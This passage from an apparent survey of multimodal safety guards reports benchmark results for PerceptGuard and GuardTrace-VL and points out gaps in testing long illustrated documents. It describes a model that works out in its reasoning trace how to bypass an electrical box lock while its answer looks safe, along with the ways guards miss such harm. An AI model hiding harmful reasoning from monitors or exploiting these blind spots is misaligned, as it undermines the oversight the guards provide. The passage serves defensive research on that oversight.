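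Training PerceptGuard on labels alone gave 71.4% recall on the benchmark. Adding the rules raised recall to 76.2%, then training the model to write rationales raised it to 82.2%, and training it to recognise the type of attack raised it to 86.1%. The guard doesn't write rationales in use. The attack types it learned are the ones the benchmark uses, which gives it an advantage over the other guards. On undisguised requests, it did no better than GuardReasoner-Omni (85.4% against 85.9%).

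PerceptGuard flagged 8.5% of 550 harmless requests made from the leftover harmless parts of harmful ones, compared with 24.0% for GuardReasoner-Omni.

An operator could check the finished video instead, but this is also difficult. Human experts judged 76% of 32,592 generated clips harmful, while a majority vote of three AI judges flagged only 49%. The AI judges sometimes missed harm that picture and sound conveyed together. The experts knew what each attack was meant to produce, which probably made the harm easier to spot.

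### When a model reasons about a picture

Harmful content can also appear in a model's reasoning trace. In an example from *GuardTrace-VL* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model receives a picture of a locked electrical distribution box. The model works out how to get past the lock in its trace, but recommends calling a professional in its answer. A guard that checks only the question and answer misses the method. A text-only trace guard such as ReasoningShield can detect the method but can't identify the type of box, because it doesn't process the picture. GuardTrace-VL checks the picture, question, trace and answer together and gives a single verdict.

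To train it, Xiang and colleagues paired written questions from safety datasets with matching pictures, unrelated pictures, pictures of the text itself, or no picture. Three open reasoning models generated the reasoning traces and answers. Three other models then labelled each exchange as safe, potentially harmful or harmful, much as in ReasoningShield's data.

The guard, built on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, was trained in three stages, starting with the exchanges on which all three labelling models agreed. It first learned to imitate the analyses of 4,625 of these exchanges. It then learned to prefer the majority's analysis over the minority's on 4,950 exchanges with a split vote. The last stage used 287 exchanges on which all three models disagreed, which human experts had labelled, and 726 that the guard still got wrong. The first stage raised average F1 from 47.7 to 90.7, and the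 other two added only 2.4 points.

The test set has 2,000 exchanges, and three experts checked every label. About 54% are unsafe, counting the potentially harmful ones.

| Guard | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| GuardTrace-VL 3B | 93.1 |
| GPT-5 | 88.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 84.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 79.5 |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | 74.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision 11B | 73.3 |
| *Flagging everything* | 70.1 |
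| OpenAI moderation service | 64.9 |

GuardTrace-VL still scored 91 to 92 on the half of the test whose questions came from sources outside its training data. The older guards did barely better than flagging everything, but their prompts may partly explain this. The general models received GuardTrace-VL's prompt, which defines the middle level of harm, while the older guards used their own fixed prompts. In a separate check on 150 exchanges, Qwen2.5-VL 32B's F1 fell from 82.8 to 59.6 when Llama Guard's prompt replaced the researchers' labelling prompt.

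These averages also mix exchanges where only the trace is unsafe with ones where the answer is unsafe too, so they don't show how often the guard catches cases like the electrical box. Those cases are the main reason for building the guard.

### What is lost without the picture

Xiang and colleagues gave three text-only guards machine-written captions in place of the images. The best of them, ReasoningShield, scored 88.9 on the subset with attack images, compared with 92.4 for GuardTrace-VL. They conclude that captions can't fully convey the visual evidence. But the two guards were also trained differently, so the 3.5-point gap can't be attributed entirely to the missing images. Running GuardTrace-VL on captions would isolate the effect of replacing the images.

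In the supplement to *GuardTrace-VL*, ReasoningShield outscores GuardTrace-VL on text-only traces, 90.2 to 88.1, so it isn't simply the weaker guard, although it had trained on data from two of that test's four sources. The supplement also tests guards on 500 image-question-answer sets without traces. Qwen3Guard, which received no picture or caption, scored 77.9, Llama Guard 4, which received the picture, scored 77.7, and GuardTrace-VL scored 84.6. A picture evidently helps only if the guard has learned to use it, and in many of these items the harm is clear from the text.

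### Combinations without a good test

Each of the main benchmarks covers one or two of these difficulties and leaves out the others.

| Benchmark | What one input contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| LongGuard | Up to 32,768 words | Images, sound and video |
| *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* | A short sequence of images | Text and unrelated images |
| *Multi2AV-Safety* | Two to four media | Long documents and reasoning traces |
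| *GuardTrace-VL* | A question, usually an image, a trace and an answer | Long documents and image sequences |

None of them tests a long illustrated document, such as a manual in which a diagram on page 3 becomes dangerous when combined with the instructions on page 40. The training data has the same gap. Zhu, Liu and colleagues state that their data consists mainly of examples with a single medium or a pair of media, and Zhu, Wen and colleagues say that a shortage of public data limits progress on text interleaved with other media.

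Existing results suggest that the usual workarounds would do badly on such a manual. Checking it page by page would miss the connection between the two pages, and false positives would add up. Extracting the text would lose the diagram. Reading everything at once would weaken the signal from both pages, though by how much is unknown for documents with pictures.

Reasoning traces about several images are another gap, though these traces might help a text guard. A model that reasons about the pills, the bottle and the man may write down what connects them, which is evidence the guard can't get from the pictures.
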